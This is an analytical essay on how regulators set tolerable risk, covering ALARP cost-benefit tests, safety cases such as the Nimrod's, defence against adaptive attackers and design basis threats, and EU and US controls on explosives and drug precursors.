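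Now suppose that somebody proposes adding a water curtain, a row of sprays that knocks down escaping gas. It would cost £2 million and reduce the chance of the accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. It would avert only 0.02 expected deaths over 25 years, worth £33,000. The cost is about 60 times the benefit, which is grossly disproportionate even with a factor of 10, so the operator may leave it out. The residual risk is then a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills ten people. The operator must keep reviewing it, and if a cheaper water curtain comes on the market, the answer may change. (The example leaves out discounting and the money saved by avoiding damage to the plant.)

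The disproportion factor is controversial because the money could do more good elsewhere. The valve prevents a tenth of a death for £800,000, while the same money would prevent nearly half a death if spent on measures that cost £1.65 million per death prevented. HSE replies that cost and benefit estimates are imprecise and that errors do more harm when the risk is high, so decisions should err on the side of safety. This is a good reason for some bias towards safety, but it doesn't show that the factor should be 10 rather than 3.

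The result also depends heavily on the first estimate, which usually comes from the operator. If the engineers had put the original risk at 1 in 10,000 and the valve had cut it to 1 in 50,000, the cost would have been 24 times the benefit and the operator could have refused to install it. The operator would not discover the error from experience, because at either level of risk the plant would have at least about a 99% chance of running for 25 years without the accident. An operator who wants a particular answer can therefore choose assumptions that produce it, perhaps without quite realising it.

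Estimates of the same risk can differ widely. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### When a limit becomes a target

Some critics think the framework produces too much safety. ONR, which took over nuclear regulation from HSE, gives its inspectors pairs of numbers that mark the boundaries between the regions. A new facility should not exceed the upper number. Once it reaches the lower one, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

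For radiation that reaches the public in normal operation, the lower number is 0.02 millisieverts a year. ONR gets this by dividing the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million by an estimated 5% chance of death per sievert. The 5% figure assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, which is highly uncertain. The average person in Britain normally receives more than a hundred times 0.02 millisieverts a year.

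*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a government taskforce, found that operators and regulators treat these lower numbers as targets. In one reactor design, the developer added expensive filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In 2006, HSE, then the nuclear regulator, also lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. If each improvement becomes the standard for the next plant, the standard rises without anyone deciding that the remaining risk is intolerable.

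The taskforce's examples may not be typical, because its job was to speed up nuclear construction and its report gives no references for its case studies. The mechanism is still plausible, since an operator who adds a filter avoids an argument with the regulator and can often pass the cost on to customers.

Fingleton also wants to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of simple proportion. He argues that the case law is inconsistent, citing Lord Mance's view in the Supreme Court that "gross disproportion" was "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". The court examined the test in 2011, according to *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025). Under a test of simple proportion, the operator in the example above would have a much better case for refusing the valve.

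In March 2026 the UK government told Parliament that a panel of independent experts would review how the nuclear sector interprets the tolerability framework. The panel was due to report by June, and ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. At the end of September a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, found that clarifications of some risk definitions were more than 90 days late, as Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. ONR is rewriting the principles its inspectors use and expects to publish them in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

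### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk ignores how many people an accident would kill. It gives the same result for a plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one neighbour and a plant with that chance of killing a thousand neighbours together. Engineers therefore also use frequency-number (FN) curves, which show, for each number N, how often accidents that kill N or more people are likely to happen.

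As one fixed point for such a curve, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where several large fuel and chemical installations stood close to a town. HSE studied the risk, Parliament discussed it, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

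The limit applies to a whole site. Suppose a plant has one possible accident that would kill 60 people, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and another that would kill 150, with a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year. The combined chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is about 1 in 6,700 a year, which is within the limit. If the operator adds a process that could kill 80 people, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total rises to 1 in 4,000 and the site exceeds the limit, even though each accident alone would be within it.

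Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, who were consultants to the chemical industry, wrote in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018) that operators often misapply risk targets. They had seen companies compare a group's risk with a limit meant for individuals, or mix the two measures in one assessment. A target that is too lenient leaves people unprotected, and one that is too strict makes a company buy safety equipment it doesn't need.

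The withdrawn chemical guidance extended the Canvey Island limit to other death tolls by drawing a line through that point, so that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Accidents that kill 10 or more people may happen up to once in 1,000 years, and those that kill 100 or more up to once in 10,000 years. Some people want a steeper line, because one accident that kills ten people upsets society more than ten accidents that kill one person each. HSE accepts that people react this way and wants judgements of gross disproportion to reflect it, but the withdrawn guidance noted that recent research had questioned building this aversion into the formula. At 10 million deaths, the same line would permit one accident in a billion years. Nobody could check an estimate that low, and the line is based on a few industrial sites beside one town.

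HSE tolerates less risk when avoiding it costs less. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than rebuilding a plant beside existing ones.

### Aviation and American nuclear power

Regulators in other industries count different things, so their limits are easy to misread. To certify a large airliner, American and European regulators require each *catastrophic failure condition* to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Such a condition is a fault or combination of faults in the aircraft's systems that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people.

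Regulators derived the limit for each catastrophic failure condition, one per billion flight hours, from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them. The limit for a whole aircraft is therefore a hundred times looser than the limit for each condition, and it leaves out most crashes caused by weather or crew error. A fleet that flew 30 million hours a year and only just met the whole-aircraft limit would lose three aircraft a year to system failures.

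The requirement also depends on how engineers classify a fault's severity. Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing classed one malfunction of its new flight-control software as less than catastrophic in normal flight, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The strictest requirement therefore did not apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that began with that malfunction killed 346 people.

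The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986, defined relative to other risks. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. These limits are roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. The Commission uses the goals to guide its rules, but a plant does not have to meet them to get a licence.

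| Limit or goal | Approximate figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Death of one exposed person |
| British limit for large accidents | 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more |
| Airliner certification | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One catastrophic failure condition in one aircraft |
| US reactor goal, prompt deaths | 5 in 10 million a year | Death of an average person near the plant in a reactor accident |
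| US reactor goal, cancer | 2 in a million a year | Death of an average person in the surrounding area from cancer caused by the plant |

The American goals don't directly limit how many people one accident may kill, so a reactor in an empty desert and one beside a city could both meet them. The British limit for large accidents would distinguish between these sites, but it would barely count a rare accident that made a region uninhabitable without killing anyone quickly.

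### Safety cases and the Nimrod

In Britain's most hazardous industries, the operator has to show that its plant meets such standards by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator writes the case because it knows the plant best and is responsible for running it. A regulator then examines the case and can reject it or stop the work if the operator has not reduced the risks far enough.

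The practice grew out of a series of accidents. Britain began licensing civil nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. After a dioxin release at Seveso in Italy, European rules in the 1980s required the operators of dangerous chemical sites to submit safety reports. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to a regulator, and in 1992 Parliament approved regulations requiring this. Cullen wanted companies to look for their own hazards, because a company that only follows detailed rules may miss a danger the rules left out.

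A safety case can also give people false confidence. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The design had put fuel close to a source of ignition, and the danger had been there for decades.

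The aircraft had a recent safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up under contract to the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. When BAE Systems presented its work as complete, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell the ministry how many. The ministry's project team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ failed to challenge it.

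Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. He also wanted an independent regulator for military aviation, which the ministry set up in 2010.

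Some of these faults persist in the nuclear industry. Fingleton recommended that nuclear safety cases go back to being documents that operators use themselves, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

### What the framework presupposes

All of these methods depend on information about failure. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and combine them to estimate the chance of a rare accident. For rarer causes, engineers have to rely on judgement. HSE originally estimated that a modern reactor had about a 1 in a million chance per year of a large release of radiation, then raised the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for factors it could not quantify. One of these was the chance that operators would misunderstand what the plant was doing and switch off its safety systems, as happened at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.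 HSE judged that good design and management could keep such factors from raising the risk as much as tenfold, but it had too little data to measure their effect.

The system also has to stay much the same after the assessment, or change slowly enough for reviews to keep up. Engineers had modified the Nimrod several times, including to let it refuel in the air, and decades of safe flying in earlier configurations provided little evidence about the danger these changes created.

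An operator must also control the hazard. HSE holds companies responsible only for risks they can control, or whose consequences they can reduce, through the way they run their business. Without such an operator, nobody can do the valve calculation or install the valve. Finally, the regulator needs the expertise to recognise a bad argument and the power to refuse permission. The ministry that accepted the Nimrod's safety case also owned and flew the aircraft, so the regulator and the operator were the same body.

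Safety engineering's risk estimates mostly concern accidents. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its safety goals, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk.

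## Layers of protection against people who look for the gap

Safety calculations usually assume that nobody is trying to make the safety systems fail, so they handle sabotage badly. The assumption is reasonable for accidents, and it lets engineers build a very safe plant from fairly unreliable parts. They use defence in depth, which means arranging several protective layers so that no single failure causes harm by itself.

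### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers estimate how much a set of layers achieves with a method called layer of protection analysis. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, specialists at a 1997 conference agreed that the method needed a book, and the book appeared in 2001. An analyst picks an initiating event, such as a cooling pump that stops, and estimates how often it happens. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails on demand:

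frequency of the harm = frequency of the initiating event × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Suppose a pump stops once every ten years, and this causes an explosion only if three layers of protection all fail: an operator who responds to a temperature alarm, an automatic shutdown, and a relief valve that vents the pressure. If each layer fails one time in ten when needed, the explosion happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

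According to *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide to the method by the consultancy Primatech, the multiplication is valid only if all the events are independent. Suppose instead that the alarm and the automatic shutdown read the same temperature sensor, which sticks on one demand in 50. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several layers at once. Each layer still fails once in ten demands overall, so testing them separately would reveal nothing wrong. But the two now fail together on about 2.7% of demands instead of 1%, with 2% due to the stuck sensor and the rest to separate faults that coincide. The explosion would then happen once in 3,800 years. If the two layers always failed together, it would happen once in 1,000 years, as though the plant had only two layers.

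Adding more layers does little to fix this unless they are independent. A fourth layer that read the same sensor would reduce the frequency of the explosion by less than a quarter, whereas an independent one would reduce it by nine-tenths.

Analysts are supposed to be strict about what counts as a layer. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, refers to four requirements in the industrial standard IEC 61511: independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. Independence is the hardest to establish, because layers can share a power supply or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake twice.

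### When the initiating event is a person

A saboteur who knows about the sensor can jam it instead of waiting for it to stick. Jamming it removes two layers at once, so an attempt to cause the explosion then succeeds one time in ten. Simply multiplying the layers' failure probabilities would have put the chance at one in 1,000.

"Fails once in ten demands" can also describe two different situations. A lock might jam open at random one time in ten, or a night patrol might check nine doors and always skip the tenth. Both protect equally well against someone who tries a door by chance. But an intruder who discovers the skipped door can get in every time and tell other people about it, so the patrol's failure rate against them rises from 10% to 100% without any change in the building.

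Attackers also choose their route. Suppose a site has three independent layers at its main gate and one at its delivery entrance, and every layer again fails one time in ten. If intruders split evenly between the two entrances, about 5% get in. If they scout the site first, they will all use the delivery entrance, so 10% get in, and spending more on the main gate won't stop any of them.

Some of this adaptation helps the defender. A visible guard may deter people from trying at all, whereas a relief valve does not make a pump less likely to fail. But whether adaptation helps or hurts the defender, the frequency of attempts and the chance of success depend on each other, so an analyst who estimates them separately and multiplies them will get the wrong answer.

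### Cox's critique

After the attacks of September 2001, several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect relied on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. This resembles calculating expected misuse as attempts × chance of success × harm, and it has the same weakness.

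The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such methods can misdirect spending. He examined RAMCAP, a framework the Department of Homeland Security used, and then the formula itself. One of his counterexamples shows that the formula can rank two risks in the wrong order if its three terms are correlated.

In an invented example, a warehouse is badly guarded for half the year, when 90% of attacks would succeed, and well guarded for the other half, when 10% would. Its average vulnerability is 50%. The chance that somebody attacks it during the year is 10%, so the formula gives a 5% chance of a successful attack. But the attackers watch the warehouse and attack only when it is badly guarded, so the real chance is 9%. A second warehouse has the same 10% chance of attack and a constant vulnerability of 70%, so its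 risk is 7%. If the losses would be equal, an analyst who used the formula would protect the second warehouse first, although the first is in more danger.

One toy example is enough to refute a general rule, although supporters of the formula have complained that such examples prove little about real assessments. Cox did not establish how often real rankings come out wrong, because an example can't show that.

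Cox's alternative was a two-level model. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him as saying that the "defender predicts attacker's best response to defender's own actions", and the defender then uses that prediction to choose what to do. Suppose a city has ten guards to divide between a station, where a successful attack would kill 100 people, and a harbour, where it would kill 80. Without guards, an attack on either has a 50% chance of success, and each guard lowers that chance by four percentage points at the place they protect. Officials believe 90% of attackers would choose the station.

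If that 90% were fixed, the best plan would be to put all ten guards at the station, which would cut the expected toll of an attack from 49 to 13. But attackers who see the guards will go to the harbour, where the expected toll is 40. With six guards at the station and four at the harbour, the expected toll is 26 at the station and about 27 at the harbour, so attackers gain almost nothing by switching. This split is much better for the city, even though it looks worse under the original estimate of the threat.

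The two-level model assumes that the defender knows what attackers want and what they can see. An attacker who cares about a symbolic target, or who lives near the station, may not switch targets. The model is safest as a check on a plan. Before spending the money, somebody should ask where a sensible attacker would go next.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was an outside assessment requested by Congress. The committee considered the department's general concept of risk sound, but many of its offices' applications of that concept seriously deficient. It recommended that the department treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, "fully appreciating the complexity involved with each term in the case of terrorism".

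The difference between a function and a product matters here because a function allows the threat to depend on the vulnerability. The National Research Council also wanted the department to build its social science expertise. That follows from the same problem, because engineers have no failure records to show how people choose targets and react to obstacles.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear security avoids much of the difficulty by describing an attacker instead of estimating the probability of an attack. This description, called the design basis threat, defines the attacker that a facility must be able to withstand. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, American regulations have included one since 1979, and operators must defend against it "with high assurance".

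The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance on how a state should write a design basis threat, a document describing the attackers a nuclear site must be protected against. Intelligence agencies, police and regulators begin by gathering evidence on who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. They can drop groups that are incapable of causing an unacceptable release of radiation, or that seem to have neither the motive nor the intention, though the IAEA urges caution about dropping a highly capable group for lack of motive. They should not drop a group because the existing guards would defeat it. If they did, the operator might later remove those guards, reasoning that no attacker in the document made them necessary.

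Officials then combine the remaining groups into a few types of attacker. Each type should have a credible combination of traits, rather than the largest numbers, best weapons and deepest inside knowledge found in any group. The IAEA's model document is a form with blanks for the number of attackers, their weapons, explosives and tools, any help from insiders, and whether they are willing to die.

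Policy considerations then affect how strong an attacker officials assume. If the intelligence is thin, they may assume a stronger attacker as a precaution. To limit costs, they may assume a weaker one. The IAEA suggests that they compare the cost of protection with the facility's benefit to society, and with what society spends to protect chemicals or biological agents that could do similar harm. The attacker described in the final document therefore depends partly on evidence and partly on a decision about how much to spend. Officials then adapt the description to particular sites. The IAEA suggests reviewing it about every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if an event changes the threat assessment.

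The operator has to turn the description into attack scenarios, including some where an insider helps or a cyberattack disables the alarms. For each scenario, it estimates the attackers' route, how long each barrier would delay them, and how likely the sensors are to detect them.

The order of the layers matters here, but simply multiplying their failure rates ignores it. Suppose attackers need two minutes to cross a fence and six more to break through the inner doors, and guards take five minutes to arrive after an alarm. If there is a sensor on the fence, the guards arrive with at least a minute to spare. If the only sensor is behind the first inner door, when the attackers have three minutes of work left, the guards arrive two minutes too late. The fence and doors are equally strong in both cases, but slowing the attackers down helps the guards only after the attackers have been detected.

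### The attacker beyond the line

Every design basis threat leaves out attackers stronger than the one it describes. The IAEA says that the state sets a threshold of capability, balancing cost and other considerations, and that responsibility for countering attackers above it rests "primarily with the State", though the operator may still have to help or limit the damage. This approach explicitly accepts some residual risk from malicious people.

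The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in *Design Basis Threat* (2007) that it did not intend its rule to cover the worst case or every conceivable attack, since "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". To decide how many attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defend against, its staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, and studied training manuals and attacks on protected sites.

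Some members of the public wanted plants to defend against at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in September 2001. The Commission replied that one official report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The largest attack in the record therefore involved either 19 people or about five, depending on what one calls an attack. The Commission keeps its own number secret so that attackers can't plan around it, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the number is high enough.

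Attack from the air was the most disputed exclusion. About 820 of the 919 public comments favoured steel-beam shields around reactors or something similar. The Commission rejected the idea. It reasoned that shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons that no private security force should have, so active defence belonged to the federal government. Operators did have to prepare measures to limit the damage from a crash, and the Commission judged that these measures and better airline security were sufficient together.

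This division of labour is sensible, but making the state responsible does not ensure that it has a fighter aircraft in the right place. An attack by a group slightly larger than the one in the document is just as dangerous when the law makes the state responsible for stopping it. The arrangement works only if the state plans for the threats the operator is excused from handling, which is why the IAEA wants the operator's contingency plan coordinated with the state's.

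In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping the rule that a nuclear plant needs at least ten armed responders. Its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would keep the design basis threat but let each operator work out how many responders it needs to meet it. Operators could also rely partly on police or other outside armed responders, or entirely on them if the Commission agreed in advance. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold one annually. The Commission estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. In April the Commission also voted to refocus its security inspections, using about half the previous resources.

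Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticizes the proposal in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). He argues that local police have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training for such a fight. The group also argues that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh defends the proposal as a move away from the threats and technologies of the past.

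The number ten was not special, and a requirement to defeat a stated attacker is a better standard than a head count if somebody tests it honestly. Lyman's point about delay is stronger. If the barriers in the example above hold for six minutes after the alarm and the police need twenty, the plant fails the test however good the police are.

### What carries over, and the limits on attackers

Layers of protection are still useful against people, because even an attacker who knows about all of them needs time and skill to get past each one. Delay and detection matter more against attackers than against accidents, because they give someone the chance to intervene. Stating who must stop which attacker also helps, if only by showing the gap between the operator's duties and the state's.

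Fixed failure rates do not carry over to deliberate attacks. A lock that stopped 90% of last year's burglars may stop none of this year's once one of them has learned how to defeat it. Defenders also cannot assume that layers are independent just because they have not failed together before, since attackers look for whatever the layers have in common. The best substitute for a failure rate is to have skilled people attack the system. In the Commission's mock attacks, the opposing team studies the plant's defences and decides whether to concentrate on one entrance or split up. The outcome shows how the plant performed against that team on that day, which is less than a failure rate would provide but has some bearing on the real threat.

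Even adaptive attackers can fail, because real attackers have limited skill, money and time, and most of them are afraid of being caught. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 30% chance of ending in arrest. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are arrested will succeed only about 3% of the time. If the chance of arrest is just 1%, the same attacker will succeed about half the time. An imperfect barrier therefore protects far better when failure is dangerous for the attacker than when the attacker can probe it anonymously from another country.

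These limits also make it possible to bound the number of attackers, even if nobody can measure it well. The Commission's statistics on group size provide one bound. Another comes from an analysis that Schneier quotes in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have had to rise 35-fold before the annual risk to an individual reached 1 in 100,000, the level the analysts thought would begin to be unacceptable.

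That is good evidence against assuming that attackers are everywhere. It is weaker evidence about rare, very deadly attacks, and the defences being evaluated may account for some of the low toll. The bound also holds only for the period the data cover. If few people attempt a kind of attack because few have the skill, anything that supplies the skill will raise the number of attempts, and the increase will not appear in the statistics until some of those people have tried.

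## Chemical controls when the knowledge is already public

Instructions for making explosives have been in libraries for generations and online for decades, and nobody can withdraw them. Even the law that resulted from the 1995 bomb-instructions bill did not remove them from circulation. But someone with a recipe still needs chemicals, so governments control those by restricting who may buy them and asking sellers to report suspicious purchases.

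Materials are easier to control than information. Any number of people can keep using copies of a file, but each new plot needs a new supply of chemicals. Buyers also have to deal with a seller, who can ask questions, refuse the sale or call the police. A government that acts late can still restrict future sales, even if it can do nothing about chemicals already sold. However, nearly all customers are legitimate, and any rule they can tolerate will have gaps.

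### The European rules on explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are ordinary chemicals that people can also use to make homemade explosives. Some are present at low concentrations in shampoo and printer ink, and industry uses stronger versions to treat metal and make medicines (European Commission, *Impact Assessment*, 2018).

The EU's first regulation on explosives precursors took effect in September 2014. It let each country choose between banning sales to the public, licensing buyers and only registering them. Under the weaker registration systems, a buyer only had to show an identity card. Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015 and in Brussels in 2016. According to the European Parliament's *Tackling terrorism*, about 40% of terrorist attacks in the EU between 2015 and 2017 involved such explosives. Parliament approved a stricter replacement by 616 votes to 7, and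 it has applied since 1 February 2021, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* records.

The replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), sorts chemicals into two lists. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use chemicals on the first list above a set concentration. Anyone may buy chemicals on the second list, but sellers must report suspicious purchases. Legislators considered the threat each chemical posed, the volume traded, and whether a weaker version would still serve its legitimate uses while being much less useful to a bomber. Where it would, the restriction blocks very little legitimate use.

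A country may license members of the public to buy some restricted chemicals, up to a second, higher concentration limit. Above that limit no private person can get a licence, because legislators judged that the risk outweighed the negligible legitimate use. They ended licensing altogether for four chemicals for which they found no legitimate private use. An applicant must show a need, and the authority considers whether something weaker would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and any criminal record. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose. A licence lasts at most three years, and the authority can revoke it sooner.

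Sellers then have to check their buyers. For a private buyer, the seller checks identity and licence at every sale and writes the amount on the licence. A business needs no licence, but it must identify itself, state its trade and say what it will use the chemical for. The seller has to judge whether that use fits the trade. For a regular business customer, the seller need not repeat these checks for a year unless the order changes significantly. Sellers keep the records for 18 months, since a bomber may wait a long time before using the chemicals.

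Finally, sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night. This duty applies to substances on both lists at any concentration, whether the customer is a business or a private individual. Warning signs include a buyer who can't explain the intended use or won't show identification. Sellers may refuse a suspicious sale, but they must report it even if the buyer has already left. Sellers and business users must also report significant thefts and disappearances.

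Reporting can work even when most sellers miss most warning signs. Suppose a plot needs four purchases, and each seller has a one in five chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. If those chances are independent, at least one report reaches the police 59% of the time. Each extra purchase adds to a bomber's risk because one report can expose the whole plot, whereas someone rephrasing a request to get past an AI model's filter benefits from every extra try because only one has to work. In practice, the sellers' chances of reporting are not independent, since a buyer with a good cover story will probably convince all four.

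The European Union openly accepted some of these gaps. Online marketplaces must detect and report suspicious sales, but they do not have to monitor everything on their sites, and the regulation does not make them liable for a sale they miss if their procedures were reasonable and proportionate. This is a judgement about residual risk much like ALARP, though without any numbers.

The rules also allow for attackers who change ingredients. The Commission can add a chemical to the reporting list without a new law, and can use an urgent procedure to do it. A single country can restrict a new chemical at once and give the Commission its reasons afterwards. But adding a new chemical to the restricted list, which bans its sale to the public across the EU, takes full legislation, so sellers may spend years reporting purchases of a chemical that anyone can still buy in most of Europe.

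### What the evaluations found

When the European Commission evaluated the first regulation for its 2018 proposal, it concluded that the rules had achieved some results but had not stopped people from getting the chemicals and misusing them. Too few people in the supply chain knew about the rules, the mixture of bans, licences and registers across Europe left gaps, and some countries did not inspect sellers systematically (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209*, 2018).

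The 40% figure shows that homemade explosives were still a serious problem, but it is a poor measure of the controls. It leaves out plots that collapsed because the plotters couldn't get the chemicals. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to chemicals, such as more attackers using knives or vehicles. Some of those attackers may have chosen these weapons because explosives had become too difficult, which would be a partial success, but the percentage doesn't show this.

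Some other official statistics are worse. In the same impact assessment, the Commission stated that every terrorist attack with explosives in the EU since 2000 had killed at least one person, but the bombs that four men took onto London's transport system on 21 July 2005 failed and killed nobody. The Commission also declined to describe particular incidents because the details might expose weaknesses or damage prosecutions. That is a fair reason, but without the details outsiders cannot check its conclusions. The same problem arises with American nuclear plants, because the number of attackers they must be able to defeat is secret.

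There is even less evidence on the current regulation. Sixteen EU countries and Norway now ban sales of restricted chemicals to the public, according to the list in the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). Eight others, including Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, license at least some buyers. Several countries were still drafting laws to implement the regulation years after it took effect.

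Bulgaria's government has approved a bill that would drop an older duty to label products containing explosives precursors, according to Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм*. The government's stated reason is that labels might draw attention to products useful for making explosives. A label meant to warn shop assistants can also inform a bomber, so this control on materials was itself a source of dangerous knowledge.

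The European Commission began preparing a revision of the rules in July 2024. The revision might extend them to other high-risk chemicals that people could use in attacks, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*. A public consultation ran from March to June 2025. In *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the Commission asked how serious the threat from alternative precursors was and how to control them, so it evidently expects substitution. It promised a legislative proposal for 2026 in its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025).

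The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026) reports that the review was still under way at the end of February 2026. The Commission attributed the review to continued interest in homemade explosives, as shown by manuals circulating online. It also reported that people were abusing generative AI to write instruction manuals for attacks. The document gives no cases or numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the AI-written manuals help anyone who could not have found an older one. If they do, controls on materials will matter more, because more people will reach the point of needing to buy them.

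### What a leaky control achieves

The effects of chemical controls are much easier to measure for illegal drugs than for homemade explosives. Both depend on chemicals with legitimate uses, but attacks with homemade explosives are too rare to be a good measure. Thousands of people buy illegal drugs every day, so a successful control shows up quickly in prices and hospital records.

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that apparently supplied more than half of the ingredients illegal producers nationwide were using to make methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) tracked the results in California month by month, using prices and purity from the agency's purchases and seizures, along with records of hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests. Because the shutdown was sudden, they could look for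 a sharp break at a known date, which is more convincing than a comparison of two whole years.

| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
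| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Felony arrests for methamphetamine also halved, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The control had large gaps, but it still did a lot of good for a while. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, closing two companies prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Judged by the drug's price alone, the action would have looked like a failure by the autumn, even though the drug was still much weaker than before and fewer users were in hospital.

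It was also probably the easiest such success to get, because so much of the supply ran through two companies that the agency could remove most of it at once. Producers then found other suppliers and products, and no later action could have quite the same effect on a market that had already spread out. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) studied later state laws that restricted sales of certain cold medicines. The laws cut the number of small methamphetamine laboratories by about 36%, but the economists found no change in how much of the drug people used. Larger producers elsewhere presumably supplied the customers. Having fewer small laboratories still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste.

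Bomb-makers may not recover from chemical controls as quickly as drug markets do. A drug market has many producers with a strong financial reason to find a replacement chemical, and any producer who finds one can supply the others' customers. A lone bomber has no such industry to rely on. A delay of a few months may also matter more against a plot, because it gives the police time and the plotter more chances to make a mistake or lose interest.

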